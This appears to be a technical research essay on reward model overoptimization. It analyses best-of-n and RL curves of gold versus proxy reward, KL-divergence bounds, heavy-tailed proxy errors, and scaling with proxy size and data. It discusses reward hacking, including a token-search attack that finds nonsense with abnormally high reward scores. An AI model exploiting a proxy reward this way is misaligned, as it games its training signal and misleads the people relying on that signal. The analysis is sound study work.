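| n | d | Mean gold score | Gain over one draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.336 | 0 |
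| 2 | 0.44 | 0.386 | +0.050 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.266 | −0.070 |
| 40 | 1.65 | 0.170 | −0.166 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.204 | −0.131 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.421 | +0.085 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.498 | +0.163 |
| no limit | no limit | 0.500 | +0.164 |

Gold score peaks at n = 2, falls to its lowest point at n = 42, then recovers and rises above its n = 2 value at n = 631. Someone who stopped at n = 40 would see an ordinary overoptimization curve and conclude that n = 2 was best. The corollary is misleading too, because the slopes of g at its ends are 1 and 96, which should mean that gold score improves steadily.

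HedgeTune's equation has two solutions for this g, near n = 2.3 and n = 42.3. A bisection search between 10 and 1,000 would return 42, the worst possible choice. It is safer to calculate the whole curve from the scored responses that HedgeTune already requires, and look at it.

This g is less contrived than it looks. It is the average of 2(u − u⁵) and u²⁰⁰, so it could come from two equally common kinds of prompt. On the first kind, gold reward rises with the proxy's ranking until the top third of responses, then falls. On the second, almost every response is worthless, but the few good ones are at the very top of the proxy's ranking, as might happen with a hard problem and a decent checker. Each kind alone gives a curve with at most one turn, but the average has two.

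### Where the proof goes wrong, and a condition that works

In the appendix, Khalaf and colleagues write the slope of R(n) as the integral of g(u)(1/n + log u) against the density n·uⁿ⁻¹. For a given n, the bracket is negative below u = e^(−1/n) and positive above it. Since g is never negative, the product changes sign only once. They then apply Samuel Karlin's variation-diminishing theorem, by which averaging a function with suitable weights can't increase its number of sign changes.

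Karlin's theorem doesn't apply, because it is about one fixed function averaged with weights that depend on n. Here the function itself also depends on n, with its sign change at u = 0.61 when n = 2 and at u = 0.98 when n = 42. Requiring gold reward to be non-negative doesn't make the argument work either, because adding a constant to g moves the whole curve up without creating or removing a turn.

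In slides for a NeurIPS presentation of the work, Khalaf and colleagues repeat the claim that expected true reward has at most one extremum whenever a larger parameter makes high proxy scores more likely. They again state no condition on how gold reward varies with the proxy.

A correct version needs such a condition. Differentiating the second expression for R(n), the one with g(1) in it, gives

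R′(n) = ∫ g′(u)·log(1/u)·uⁿ du.

Now n appears only in the weight uⁿ. Since log(1/u) is positive, the fixed function g′(u)·log(1/u) changes sign exactly where g turns. By Karlin's theorem, **the best-of-n curve has at most as many turns as g**. If g rises and then falls, the curve has at most one turn.

For these weights the theorem has a short proof. Let h be the fixed function, let F(n) be its integral against uⁿ, and let a be a quantile at which h changes sign. F(n)/aⁿ has the same zeros as F(n), and its derivative is the integral of h(u)·log(u/a) against (u/a)ⁿ. Since log(u/a) also changes sign at a, h(u)·log(u/a) has one sign change fewer than h. A smooth function has at most one more zero than its derivative, so F has at most one more zero than this new integral. Repeating the step removes the remaining sign changes one at a time, and an integral with none left can't be zero. F therefore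 has at most as many zeros as h has sign changes.

When n is very large, R′(n) has the same sign as g′ just below u = 1. If g rises and then falls, the curve therefore ends by falling, so it either has a single peak or falls from the start. The slope of g at u = 0 doesn't determine which. Suppose gold score rises from 0 to 1 over the lowest 10% of responses by proxy score and then falls steadily back to 0. The corollary predicts an initial improvement, but the mean gold score drops from 0.50 for a single draw to 0.37 for the best of two. Best-of-2 beats a single draw exactly when gold score and proxy quantile are positively correlated across all of the initial policy's responses.

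The same repair works for the policy that multiplies each response's initial probability by e^(λu), because the weights e^(λu) also satisfy Karlin's conditions. *The classification of term structure shapes in the two-factor Vasicek model*, a 2019 paper on interest rates, notes that exponential weights of this type are strictly totally positive of every order. Samplers that satisfy only the order-2 condition of Khalaf and colleagues may not always preserve a single peak, since that requires total positivity of order 3, according to *On Preserving or Reversing Higher-Order Unimodality and Convexity by Sign-Regular Kernels* (2025).

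### What the experiments found

The error in the theorem doesn't affect Khalaf and colleagues' measurements. They used Coste and colleagues' responses from a 1.4B Pythia model, which number 12,600 per prompt, and scored the responses to 800 prompts with their own 44-million-parameter proxies. They trained the proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with and without a quarter of the labels flipped, using four random seeds for each setting.

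Some curves rose and then fell, more often with flipped labels and with less training data. Others fell from the start. With flipped labels and 20,000 or 80,000 comparisons, some curves fell or stayed flat through low and moderate n, then rose suddenly at high n. Khalaf and colleagues call this pattern reward grokking and leave its explanation to later work.

A g that recovers near u = 1 would produce a late rise like this, but so could noise. When n approaches the size of the pool, nearly all the weight falls on the top few responses to each prompt, so the right-hand end of the curve depends on a few thousand responses out of ten million. Resampling the 800 prompts would show whether the rise persists.

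Khalaf and colleagues also tested soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one at random, favouring those with higher proxy scores. With a well-chosen setting, it reached the peak gold reward and then stayed nearly level as n grew. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that this softening reduces overoptimization, especially when the proxy is poor. Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge that their one-turn guarantee does not cover soft best-of-n.

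Anyone with a scored pool can check the condition on g by sorting responses into bands of proxy quantile and plotting each band's mean gold score. The bands should narrow towards the top, for instance by a factor of e each time, because the gold score at large n depends only on the extreme quantiles. With 800 pools of 12,600 responses, the top 0.1% still contains about 10,000 responses, enough for a precise mean. Small wiggles in the plot matter little, since best-of-n averages over a spread of rarities with a standard deviation of about 1.3 e-folds. A broad recovery in gold score at the top is a reason to distrust any formula with a single peak.

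## How far gold reward can fall at a given KL divergence

Unlike best-of-n, RL has no pool of scored responses to check a formula against, and its policies move much further from the initial policy. How far gold reward can fall at these larger KL divergences depends partly on what causes the fall and partly on a mathematical limit that applies to every method.

### What α and β are supposed to measure

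As mentioned earlier, Gao and colleagues link α to noise in the proxy and β to its failure on unfamiliar responses. The link between α and noise comes from a model in which the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise. If both are normal, the expected gain in gold score is the gain in proxy score times

Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

When gold reward and noise have equal variance, half of the gain in proxy reward is a real gain in gold reward. Such noise makes gold reward rise more slowly but never makes it fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that gold reward can fall only if the noise breaks the model's assumptions or another kind of failure occurs. They expect the second, and interpret the smooth decrease in β as the proxy gets larger as a sign of growing robustness.

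One early reader doubted that the effects separate so cleanly, and an example in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) supports that doubt. Gold scores are standard normal. The proxy score equals the gold score, plus normal noise with mean 0 and variance 4 when the gold score is between −1 and 1. The proxy is therefore unbiased at every gold score.

Suppose a policy keeps only responses above some proxy score, so that K is minus the logarithm of the share it keeps. By numerical integration, gold reward rises to about 0.74 at 1 nat, falls to about 0.31 at 3.5 nats, then rises again and exceeds its earlier peak once K reaches around 40 nats. It falls because the highest proxy scores soon come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive noise. As the threshold rises further, gold reward approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the noisy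 responses with gold scores near 1 need the least noise to pass the threshold, and this advantage grows with the threshold. A fit to the first few nats would give a positive β, even though this proxy's only flaw is noise.

Gao and colleagues' interpretation of β implies that gold reward can fall without limit. Whether it actually can depends on how bad the initial policy's rarest responses are.

### A limit for every method

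Let g be a response's gold score minus the initial policy's mean. For any function f of the response, and any policy at divergence K,

average of f under the new policy ≤ K + log(average of e^f under the initial policy).

The average of e^f under the initial policy equals the average, under the new policy, of e^f times the ratio of the initial probability to the new one. The logarithm of this average is at least the average of the logarithms, which is K less than the average of f under the new policy.

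Now take f = −tg, for any positive t. If gold scores are normal with standard deviation σ, the last term is t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

loss ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives

loss ≤ σ√(2K) = √2·σ·d.

Aouad and colleagues prove the earlier cap on gains by using f = tg instead. Gold reward therefore stays between −√2·σ·d and +√2·σ·d. Mroueh points out that a better algorithm cannot beat the upper limit, because that limit depends only on the initial policy's scores. The lower limit does too, so no algorithm or proxy can take gold reward below it.

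If gold scores are normally distributed, the limit is exact. Shifting their whole distribution down by m standard deviations gives a KL divergence of m²/2 nats, so the average can be 4.5 standard deviations lower at 10 nats and 14 lower at 100 nats. To reach this limit, a policy would have to favor the worst responses as efficiently as possible, as it would if the proxy ranked responses exactly backwards.

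The relevant σ measures only the variation among responses to the same prompt, because optimization doesn't change the prompts. It is usually smaller than the standard deviation of all gold scores, since some prompts get higher scores than others whatever the policy does. If variation within prompts accounts for half of the total variance, scaling the gold scores to unit variance leaves σ = 0.71, and gold reward has to stay between −d and +d. If the scores are not normal, σ is the standard deviation of a normal distribution with tails at least as heavy, so it can exceed the scores' actual standard deviation.

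### A higher floor for a correlated proxy

The lower limit assumes the worst possible proxy, but optimizing a proxy that correlates with gold reward can't lower gold reward as much at first. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a reasonable proxy as one with a positive correlation r with true reward under the initial policy, and prove a lower bound on true reward under optimization. Their bound uses the χ² divergence, which is the variance, under the initial policy, of the ratio of new to old probabilities.

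The idea is easy to derive for single responses. In units of standard deviations, the proxy score is r times the gold score plus a remainder that has variance 1 − r² and no correlation with gold. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise the average of that remainder by more than √((1 − r²)χ²). The rest of the proxy gain must come from gold, so

gold gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r.

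For best-of-n with continuous proxy scores, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). With normal proxy scores and a correlation of 0.9, the guaranteed gain is greatest around n = 10, at 0.71 standard deviations. It disappears by n = 60, and by n = 400 the guarantee is weaker than −√2·σ·d. Even a strong correlation measured on ordinary responses guarantees a gain over only a short stretch of the curve, because χ² grows roughly in proportion to n while K grows with log n.

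### Where the fitted curves break the limit

The fitted curves fall below the lower limit at distances beyond

(α + √2·σ)/β for the best-of-n form, and

e^((α + √2·σ)/β) for the RL form.

Near the origin, the RL form gives impossibly high values for gold reward, up to a distance of e^((α − √2·σ)/β). The table uses σ = 1 and the two invented curves that share a peak at d = 2: the best-of-n form with α = 1 and β = 0.25, and the RL form with α = 0.847 and β = 0.5.

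| K (nats) | d | Limit | Best-of-n form | RL form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | ±0.14 | 0.10 | 0.20 (too high) |
| 1 | 1 | ±1.41 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 3.2 | ±4.47 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| 25 | 5 | ±7.07 | −1.25 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 10 | ±14.1 | −15.0 (too low) | −3.0 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | ±44.7 | −218 (too low) | −27.8 |
| 10,000 | 100 | ±141 | −2,400 (too low) | −146 (too low) |

The best-of-n form falls below the lower limit at d = 9.7, or 93 nats, where it predicts that the average response scores 13.7 standard deviations below the initial policy's average. Best-of-n sampling would need about 10⁴¹ samples per prompt to reach that divergence. The problem matters more in practice when fitting a parabola in d to RL data, because RL runs can reach 93 nats.

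The RL form stays above the lower limit until d = 92, or about 8,500 nats. That is almost four times the KL divergence estimated earlier for a policy that always returns one random-looking response. The earlier RL curve, which peaks at 25 nats, stays above the limit until 2.3 million nats. The RL form in the table is too high below d = 0.32, or 0.1 nats.

So neither formula can be right at every distance if gold scores have normal tails, but the limit is too loose to correct an ordinary extrapolation. It doesn't constrain the zero crossing, because zero is always between the two limits. A smaller σ tightens the limit somewhat. With σ = 0.71, the parabola passes it at 64 nats and the RL form at about 1,600.

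Mroueh also tries to explain the fall itself, with an upper bound on gold reward of the form

√(2σ²K) − δK′.

Here K′ is the divergence of a policy optimized for gold reward with the same KL penalty, and δ describes how fast the proxy's overestimation grows. If K′ equals K, this is the best-of-n form with α = √2·σ and β = δ. The falling term is an assumption about the proxy, so this doesn't derive the formula, and the assumption can't hold at every distance. If σ = 1 for both proxy and gold scores, and K′ equals K, the upper bound drops below −√2·d once K exceeds 8/δ². For δ = 0.25 that happens at 128 nats, so the assumption must have failed by then.

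### How bad the rarest responses would have to be

A loss that grows in proportion to K is possible if gold scores have an exponential lower tail. Suppose the share of the initial policy's responses with g below −t shrinks by a factor of e each time t grows by c. Keeping only the responses below −t then costs about t/c nats, and their average is −(t + c), so the loss grows by c for every extra nat. Mroueh's general result for tails of this type adds a term cK to the limit:

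√2·σ·d + cK.

The best-of-n form stays within this wider limit at all distances only if c is at least β, which is 0.25 in the example. For the RL form in the table, a c of 0.002 is enough, because √K log K grows only slightly faster than √K. The best-of-n form therefore requires very bad responses to be far more common than under a normal distribution, while the RL form requires a lower tail only slightly heavier than normal.

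With a power-law tail, limiting the KL divergence K does not limit how far gold reward can fall. Suppose gold scores below −t have probability 1/t³ when t is large, so that scores below −10,000 have a probability of one in a trillion. A policy that returned such responses one time in a thousand and otherwise behaved normally would lose at least 10 units of gold reward on average, with a KL divergence of only about 0.02 nats.

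| Lower tail of the initial policy's gold scores | Largest possible loss | Can a fitted curve fall forever? |
|---|---|---|
| Has a floor | Stops at the floor | No |
| Normal | Grows as √K | No |
| Exponential, with scale c | Grows as K | RL form yes; best-of-n form only if c is at least β |
| Power law | Unlimited even at small K | Yes |

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces K with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in a response's probability more heavily. It proves an upper limit on gains for a range of tails, including some heavier than exponential, and the same argument with the sign reversed limits losses. Best-of-n is safer than an arbitrary policy here because it can't make any response more than n times as likely. The policy in the power-law example makes some responses a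 billion times as likely, which would take best-of-n at least a billion samples.

Which row applies to a real gold score depends partly on whether the score is bounded. Mroueh objects to assuming bounded rewards because reward models usually end in a linear layer whose output has no built-in bound. Kwa and colleagues reply, in effect, that a model with a finite context window has only finitely many possible inputs, so its scores must have a minimum and a maximum, though they can still behave like a heavy-tailed distribution up to those bounds. A gold reward model therefore has a minimum score, but its value is usually unknown.

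A win rate cannot fall below 0%. Suppose it starts at 50% and peaks at 70%. The best-of-n form then predicts a negative win rate beyond 2.9 times the peak distance, and the RL form does so beyond 4.7 times. If the peak is at 10 nats, these thresholds are at about 82 and 216 nats. For win rates, the 0% floor is a much more useful check than the √2·σ·d limit.

There is little direct evidence about lower tails. Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 short responses from Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal but skewed left, with the longer tail on the low side. Their further checks concerned high scores, which matter for exploiting a proxy. Anyone with a gold model could easily check the lower tail by scoring many of the initial policy's responses and plotting the logarithm of the share below each score. On that plot, an exponential tail is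 a straight line, and a normal tail bends downward towards the extreme scores.

### When gold reward returns to zero or levels off

*Catastrophic Goodhart* models the proxy score as the gold score plus error. In this model, the effect of strong optimization on the gold score depends mainly on the upper tail of the error.

If the error has a heavy upper tail and gold reward has a light one, some policies get an arbitrarily high proxy reward at almost no KL divergence. The arithmetic is the same as in the power-law example, with the signs reversed. Returning a response with an error above 10,000 one time in a thousand adds at least 10 to the average proxy reward and requires a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats. At that divergence, average gold reward with normal tails can't move by more than 0.2σ in either direction, so it is still near its initial level. Kwa and colleagues call this failure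 to improve gold reward catastrophic Goodhart.

This return to the initial level happens at the left edge of the plot, where d is close to zero, and there is no reason for gold reward to become negative afterwards, so it is different from the zero crossing of a fitted curve. Kwa and colleagues also say that such policies are just one of many families with high proxy reward, and that training won't necessarily find them.

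Their second model is closer to a curve of gold reward against d. It keeps only the responses whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, so K grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of gold and has a sufficiently heavier tail than gold, the average gold score approaches its initial value, because a huge proxy score is then almost certainly due to a huge error, which carries no information about quality. Gold reward can rise at first, but it approaches zero as d goes to infinity, and neither fitted formula can describe this.

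Kwa and colleagues conclude that, with independent, light-tailed error and unbounded gold scores, gold reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. This is too broad, because their definition of light tails includes exponential ones. If gold scores are standard normal and the error is independent and exponential with a mean of 1, the policy with the highest proxy reward at each KL divergence has a gold reward of 0.5 at 0.4 nats, 0.9 at 7 nats and 0.99 at 95 nats, and never exceeds 1. There is also no best policy once the penalty coefficient falls to 1, because the proxy reward can then outgrow the penalty. The conclusion requires errors with tails lighter than exponential, a condition the paper imposes in the threshold version.

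They acknowledge that their theory doesn't predict the curves of Gao and colleagues, because the open reward models they tested seemed light-tailed, and light-tailed error that is independent of quality shouldn't make gold reward fall. They attribute the fall to a dependence between error and quality, in which high-error responses tend to have features that the gold model scores badly. The noise example shows that even a subtle dependence, in the size of the error rather than its average, can be enough to cause a fall.

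Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the independence assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. In their first case, gold and error are jointly normal, and gold keeps growing as long as it varies more than the error, whatever the correlation between them. For the policy with the highest proxy reward at each K, gold reward plotted against d is a straight line in this case, so correlation between normal scores can't produce a peak.

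In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, gold scores are exponential with a mean of 1, and the error has a power-law tail. Large errors go with low gold scores, so raising the threshold pushes gold towards its minimum of zero. They find that gold falls faster as the threshold rises when the error has a lighter tail. Measured in nats of KL divergence, however, the decline has the same speed for every tail they consider, because the average gold score at a high threshold is close to the share of responses above it, which is e^(−K). Gold reward soon levels off at −1.

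*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a similar range of outcomes, in which optimization is useful while the goal has a heavier tail than the error, but becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail gets heavier.

Zhang and colleagues tested heavy tails in real training runs. They trained a 1.5B model against a 0.5B proxy and used a separate 1.7B reward model for the gold score. To make the proxy's tails heavier, they raised the absolute value of each proxy score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign. Gold reward rose and then collapsed under an ordinary KL penalty, but typically rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties.

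The powers don't change how the proxy ranks responses, so they would have no effect on best-of-n. The shape of an RL curve therefore depends on the scale of the proxy scores as well as their order, and a best-of-n experiment with the same proxy can't show the effect of scale. The comparison between penalties is less clear because all runs used the same penalty coefficient, and for the same change in policy, a Rényi penalty of the orders tested is at least as large as a KL penalty. Some of the stability may come from holding the policy closer to its starting point.

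It is also uncertain how often proxies have heavy tails without such help. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. Returning the best one 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by only 0.026. More recently, Zhang and colleagues describe an attack, TOMPA, that searches directly over tokens and finds nonsense with abnormally high scores. Some reward models therefore have extreme scores, but their effect on an RL curve depends on whether training finds them.

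### Where an unbounded loss comes from

Gao and colleagues compare their β term with a model from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), in which optimizing an incomplete proxy can cause an arbitrarily large loss. In the model, utility increases with each of several attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so raising some attributes eventually requires lowering others. The proxy omits at least one attribute, and the optimizer takes resources from anything omitted to raise the rest.

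Their main theorem needs two conditions. The first, loosely, is that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. For any chosen level of utility, there is a floor on that attribute low enough that fully optimizing the proxy leaves utility at or below that level.

Each attribute in this model has a minimum, so the loss is finite for any given set of minimums. It becomes arbitrarily large only across problems with lower and lower minimums. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommender that has four attributes, whose squares may add up to at most 100. Utility is the sum of the attributes, and the proxy covers only advertising revenue and engagement quality. If the proxy is the sum of those two, the optimizer raises each to 7.07 and leaves content diversity and community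 well-being at zero, since negative values would also add to the sum of squares. Utility ends at 14.1 and the best possible is 20, so the loss can't exceed 5.9 from any starting point.

The model also has no KL divergence, because its optimizer moves through states of the world over time and there is no initial distribution of responses to measure from. It gives a reason for gold reward to fall, but doesn't explain why the fall would follow βd² or βd log d.

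Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a similar warning for true reward bounded between −1 and 1. A policy chosen without any information about the environment or the true reward does little good or harm, like an untrained robot that falls over. A very capable agent pursuing an arbitrary goal may do far worse, because it can bring about extreme outcomes that nobody wanted. They define a catastrophe as a true reward below some threshold between the rewards of these two baselines.

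They prove that avoiding this under full optimization requires a proxy with a great deal of information about the true reward. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, optimizing an arbitrary goal gives at most about 0.01, and even a capable agent has at most a one-in-a-million chance of bringing about any particular outcome. Their bound then requires at least 2.3 million bits. One comparison between two responses provides at most one bit, and Gao and colleagues used 100,000 comparisons. But the theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about another. Reward models generalize, which can greatly reduce the information needed. Marklund and colleagues analyze one simple kind of generalization and argue that the requirement may remain large.

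They also prove that weak optimization can help, provided that some of the equally good uninformed policies turn out better than others. In that case, however little information about the true reward is allowed, optimizing some proxy within that limit under a strong enough KL penalty beats the best uninformed policy. Together, the two results allow gold reward to rise under light optimization and fall under heavy optimization, as in the 2022 experiment. The lowest possible true reward is −1, however far the policy moves.

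## How the peak moves with reward model size, data and repeated training

A fitted α and β describe one proxy, trained on one set of comparisons and used to optimize one policy. Small changes in them can move the peak a long way, so planning a run with a larger proxy or more data requires knowing how the coefficients change with each.

### Reward model size

Gao and colleagues varied the size of the proxy while keeping the policy and the training set the same. In the best-of-n form, both coefficients changed smoothly and roughly linearly with the logarithm of proxy size. In the RL form, α could be held constant across proxy sizes, while β fell as the proxies grew.

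The RL form gives R = α at d = 1 for any β, so if α is shared, all the curves pass through the same point at one nat. Larger proxies, which have a smaller β, give higher gold reward beyond that point but slightly less before it, because −β log d is positive when d is below 1. With α = 0.783, gold reward at K = 0.25 is 0.50 for β = 0.3 and 0.46 for β = 0.2. The form is unreliable that close to the origin, so a worse proxy probably doesn't give faster early gains in reality.

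A shared α also ties the height of the peak to its distance. The peak is at d* = e^(α/β − 1), so β = α/(1 + log d*), and the height βd* becomes

R* = αd*/(1 + log d*).

This relation could fail, unlike the fixed ratio between the zero crossing and the peak, because the RL form allows α to differ between proxies. Plotting fitted peak heights against peak distances for several proxy sizes would test the trend.

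The effect of a falling β is much larger for RL than for best-of-n. Cutting β by a third, from 0.3 to 0.2, moved the peak of the earlier RL example from 25 nats to 340 and more than doubled its height. In the best-of-n example with α = 1, cutting β by a third from 0.25 moves the peak from 4 nats to 9 and raises it from 1 to 1.5. (In samples that is still a big move, from n = 147 to about 22,000.)

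Gold reward at a given KL divergence is easier to predict than the peak. At fixed d, both forms are linear in β, so in the RL example lowering β by 0.05 adds 1.15 to gold reward at 100 nats, whether β starts at 0.3 or at 0.1. Anyone extrapolating the size trend should therefore predict the score at a planned K before the best K.

### Where the logarithmic trend runs out

If β falls linearly with the log of reward model size, it must reach zero at some finite size. With invented numbers, if β were 0.30 for a proxy of 10 million parameters and fell by 0.05 with every tenfold increase in size, it would reach zero at 10 trillion parameters. A power law through the same values at 10 million and 1 billion parameters would never reach zero. The table keeps α at 0.783.

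| Proxy parameters | β, logarithmic trend | K at the peak | β, power law | K at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.30 | 25 | 0.300 | 25 |
| 100 million | 0.25 | 71 | 0.245 | 81 |
| 1 billion | 0.20 | 340 | 0.200 | 340 |
| 10 billion | 0.15 | 4,600 | 0.163 | 2,000 |
| 100 billion | 0.10 | 856,000 | 0.133 | 17,000 |
| 10 trillion | 0 | no peak | 0.089 | 6 million |

The two trends differ by less than 0.01 in β between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, the range of the 2022 experiment. They would be hard to distinguish by fitting noisy curves in that range, but by 100 billion parameters their peaks differ by a factor of 50.

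Once the reward model is large enough for the extrapolated β to reach zero, the predicted RL curve has no peak. Nobody has observed this. By 100 billion parameters, both trends put the peak far beyond about 2,200 nats, the KL divergence of a policy that always returns one random-looking response of 200 tokens. It is reasonable to read this as a prediction of no decline within any ordinary run, which is a strong prediction to make from proxies of at most 3 billion parameters.

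Gao and colleagues warned that the synthetic method probably underestimates overoptimization more when the proxy is close in size to the gold model. Part of the fall in β may therefore come from the proxy becoming more like this particular gold model, and proxies trained on human labels may not improve as fast with size.

Recent results support the direction of the trend. In the story-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues, a 4B policy reached peak gold ratings of 1488, 1549 and 1719 with 4B, 8B and 14B judges that returned only a verdict, so judges larger than the policy still helped. When the judges wrote out their reasoning first, the peak was slightly higher with the 8B judge (1507) than with the 14B judge (1451). These peaks came between steps 420 and 460, and the ratings end at about step 460, so some runs may not have reached their true peak.

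### Policy size

The policy's size seems to have less effect on where the peak is. Gao and colleagues' 1.2B and 6B policies peaked at almost the same K against a small proxy, and they behaved similarly against a 3B proxy. The 6B policy started from a higher gold score and gained less. In either formula, a lower peak at the same distance means that α and β are smaller by the same factor, so the whole curve shrinks vertically. The larger policy also had a lower K after the same number of steps, so its peak should come later in training.

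Two policy sizes are not enough to establish a trend, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests three more (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) on medical prompts, using a weak language model to check answers against a list of criteria. A panel of reference models judged the same answers. Larger policies scored higher with the panel, but the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected grew at a comparable rate for all three sizes. The panel's scores fell little after their peak. The final checkpoint, which had the highest training score, had a panel score between 0.45% and 1.81% below the best.

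Two other results seem to disagree. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, the 1B model showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately, and the 6.9B model was less prone to it. But DPO and similar methods train a language model whose log probabilities also define the implied reward, so changing the model's size changes both the policy and the proxy. The improvement could come entirely from the better proxy.

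The other exception, which is harder to dismiss, comes from Raychev and colleagues. With a 4B reasoning judge, they found that an 8B policy peaked at around step 130 and a 4B policy at around step 320, while 0.6B and 1.7B policies peaked near the end of the recorded training. The study has no reliable KL measurements for converting these steps to KL divergences. The peaks could still be at similar KL divergences if the 8B policy moved further with each step. A larger policy moving further per step would be the reverse of what Gao and colleagues saw, though they used a different training method.

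### The amount of training data

More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization in the 2022 experiment, but α and β varied less regularly with dataset size than with proxy size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size hardly beat chance. Training on 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. Four passes over those comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.684 and left the gold score unchanged, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655.

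Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxy reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, whatever mix of size and data produced that loss. They found weak evidence for this. If it were true in general, validation loss, which takes little compute to measure, could be used to predict the peak before training the policy. Raychev and colleagues report a counterexample for accuracy, a closely related measure. Their 4B reasoning judge agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of held-out pairs after 250 training steps and on 82.3% after 300, but the policy trained with the 250-step judge was better.

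Aouad and colleagues looked for a law in the number of comparisons, M. Their gold model is Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and their proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled responses to 1,000 prompts from a chatbot-comparison site and trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with 300 per prompt. The training sets therefore range from two prompts to 1,000, so the law describes the combined effect of more comparisons and more varied prompts.

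For the 0.6B proxy with noise-free labels and best-of-n, √log M explained 99.2% of the variance in peak gold reward and log M explained 99.0%. √M explained only 80% and M only 57%, so the data rule out those two.

It is hard to tell from the measured peaks whether they follow √log M or log M, because √log M only goes from 2.53 to 3.55, and its square is nearly a straight line over so short an interval. If the peaks were exactly linear in log M, a fit in √log M to ten points with the same spacing would still explain 99.8% of the variance, so errors of even a few per cent in the measured peaks hide the difference.

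Noisy labels make it less certain whether log M or √log M fits better. Aouad and colleagues drew noisy labels from a model in which close comparisons are often wrong, which changed about a third of the labels. For the 0.6B proxy, log M fitted slightly better than √log M, both for best-of-n (95.4% against 95.1%) and for exponential tilting, an idealized form of RL that reweights a pool of responses (94.9% against 94.7%), but neither difference was significant. With noise-free labels and the two larger proxies, √log M predicted significantly better.

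Whether peak gold reward grows linearly in √log M or in log M, where M is the number of comparisons, moderately affects the predicted benefit of buying more labels. If the peak rises by G between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a hundredfold increase to 30 million would add 0.59G under √log M and 0.74G under log M.

### Why data limit the gain

The square root of log M comes from the same model as the σ√(2K) limit, in which gold rewards are independent and normally distributed. For a given prompt, each response is admissible with probability p. The developer sees M comparisons, each between two responses chosen without knowledge of their rewards.

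These comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Every other response has an expected gold reward equal to the overall mean, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The best a policy can do is to pick the top response among the admissible ones that appear in the data, of which there are about 2pM at most. The expected maximum of that many normal draws grows as the square root of the logarithm of their number. Together with the limit from KL divergence, this gives

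gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

With M = 100,000, the data limit is 4.9σ when p = 1 and 3.3σ when p = 0.001, so a thousandfold drop in relevance reduces the possible gain by only about a third.

Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to this limit. They compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which uses all the comparisons. For M = 300,000 that is 774 responses, and the comparisons give their complete ranking. Choosing the best admissible one gives a gain of the same order as the limit, and for large K and M the two differ by a factor of at most about √2. Noisy labels don't change the result for large M, because each response takes part in hundreds of comparisons and the errors average out.

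Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow in line with log(pM). In best-of-n, K is close to log n − 1, so the best n would be proportional to the amount of data, M. If the peak's K and the square of its height both grow in proportion to log M, then R*/d*, which is α/2 in the best-of-n form, is constant. More data would then leave α unchanged and reduce β in proportion to 1/√log M, a fall of only 29% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They tested the height of the peak with their fits, but not its location, so this remains a prediction.

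Taken literally, the model is also hard to reconcile with their own measurements. At n = 8,192, K is 8.0 nats. If p were 1, log M would exceed K above about 3,000 comparisons, so further data should not have raised the peak. Yet the peaks kept growing up to 300,000 comparisons, which within the model requires p to be about 1% or less. A simpler explanation is that more data make a proxy more accurate at every n, which the limit leaves out. The rewards also aren't quite normal. For all four prompts whose gold scores Aouad and colleagues plotted, the distribution had a longer tail on the low side.

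### A proxy that never causes a decline

The proxy in this theory is the best estimate of gold reward given the comparisons. A policy that sees only the data can't know more about a response than this estimate, so

expected gold reward = expected proxy reward

for every such policy. Stronger optimization of this proxy makes gold reward rise and then level off when the information in the comparisons runs out.

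A decline in expected gold reward is therefore evidence of a flawed proxy, since optimization alone does not cause one. A proxy can be flawed without containing false information. In the earlier example, gold reward fell even though the proxy was unbiased and had noise only on mediocre responses. Replacing each score with the average gold reward of the responses that receive it would remove the fall, even though the new proxy would contain no more information than the old one.

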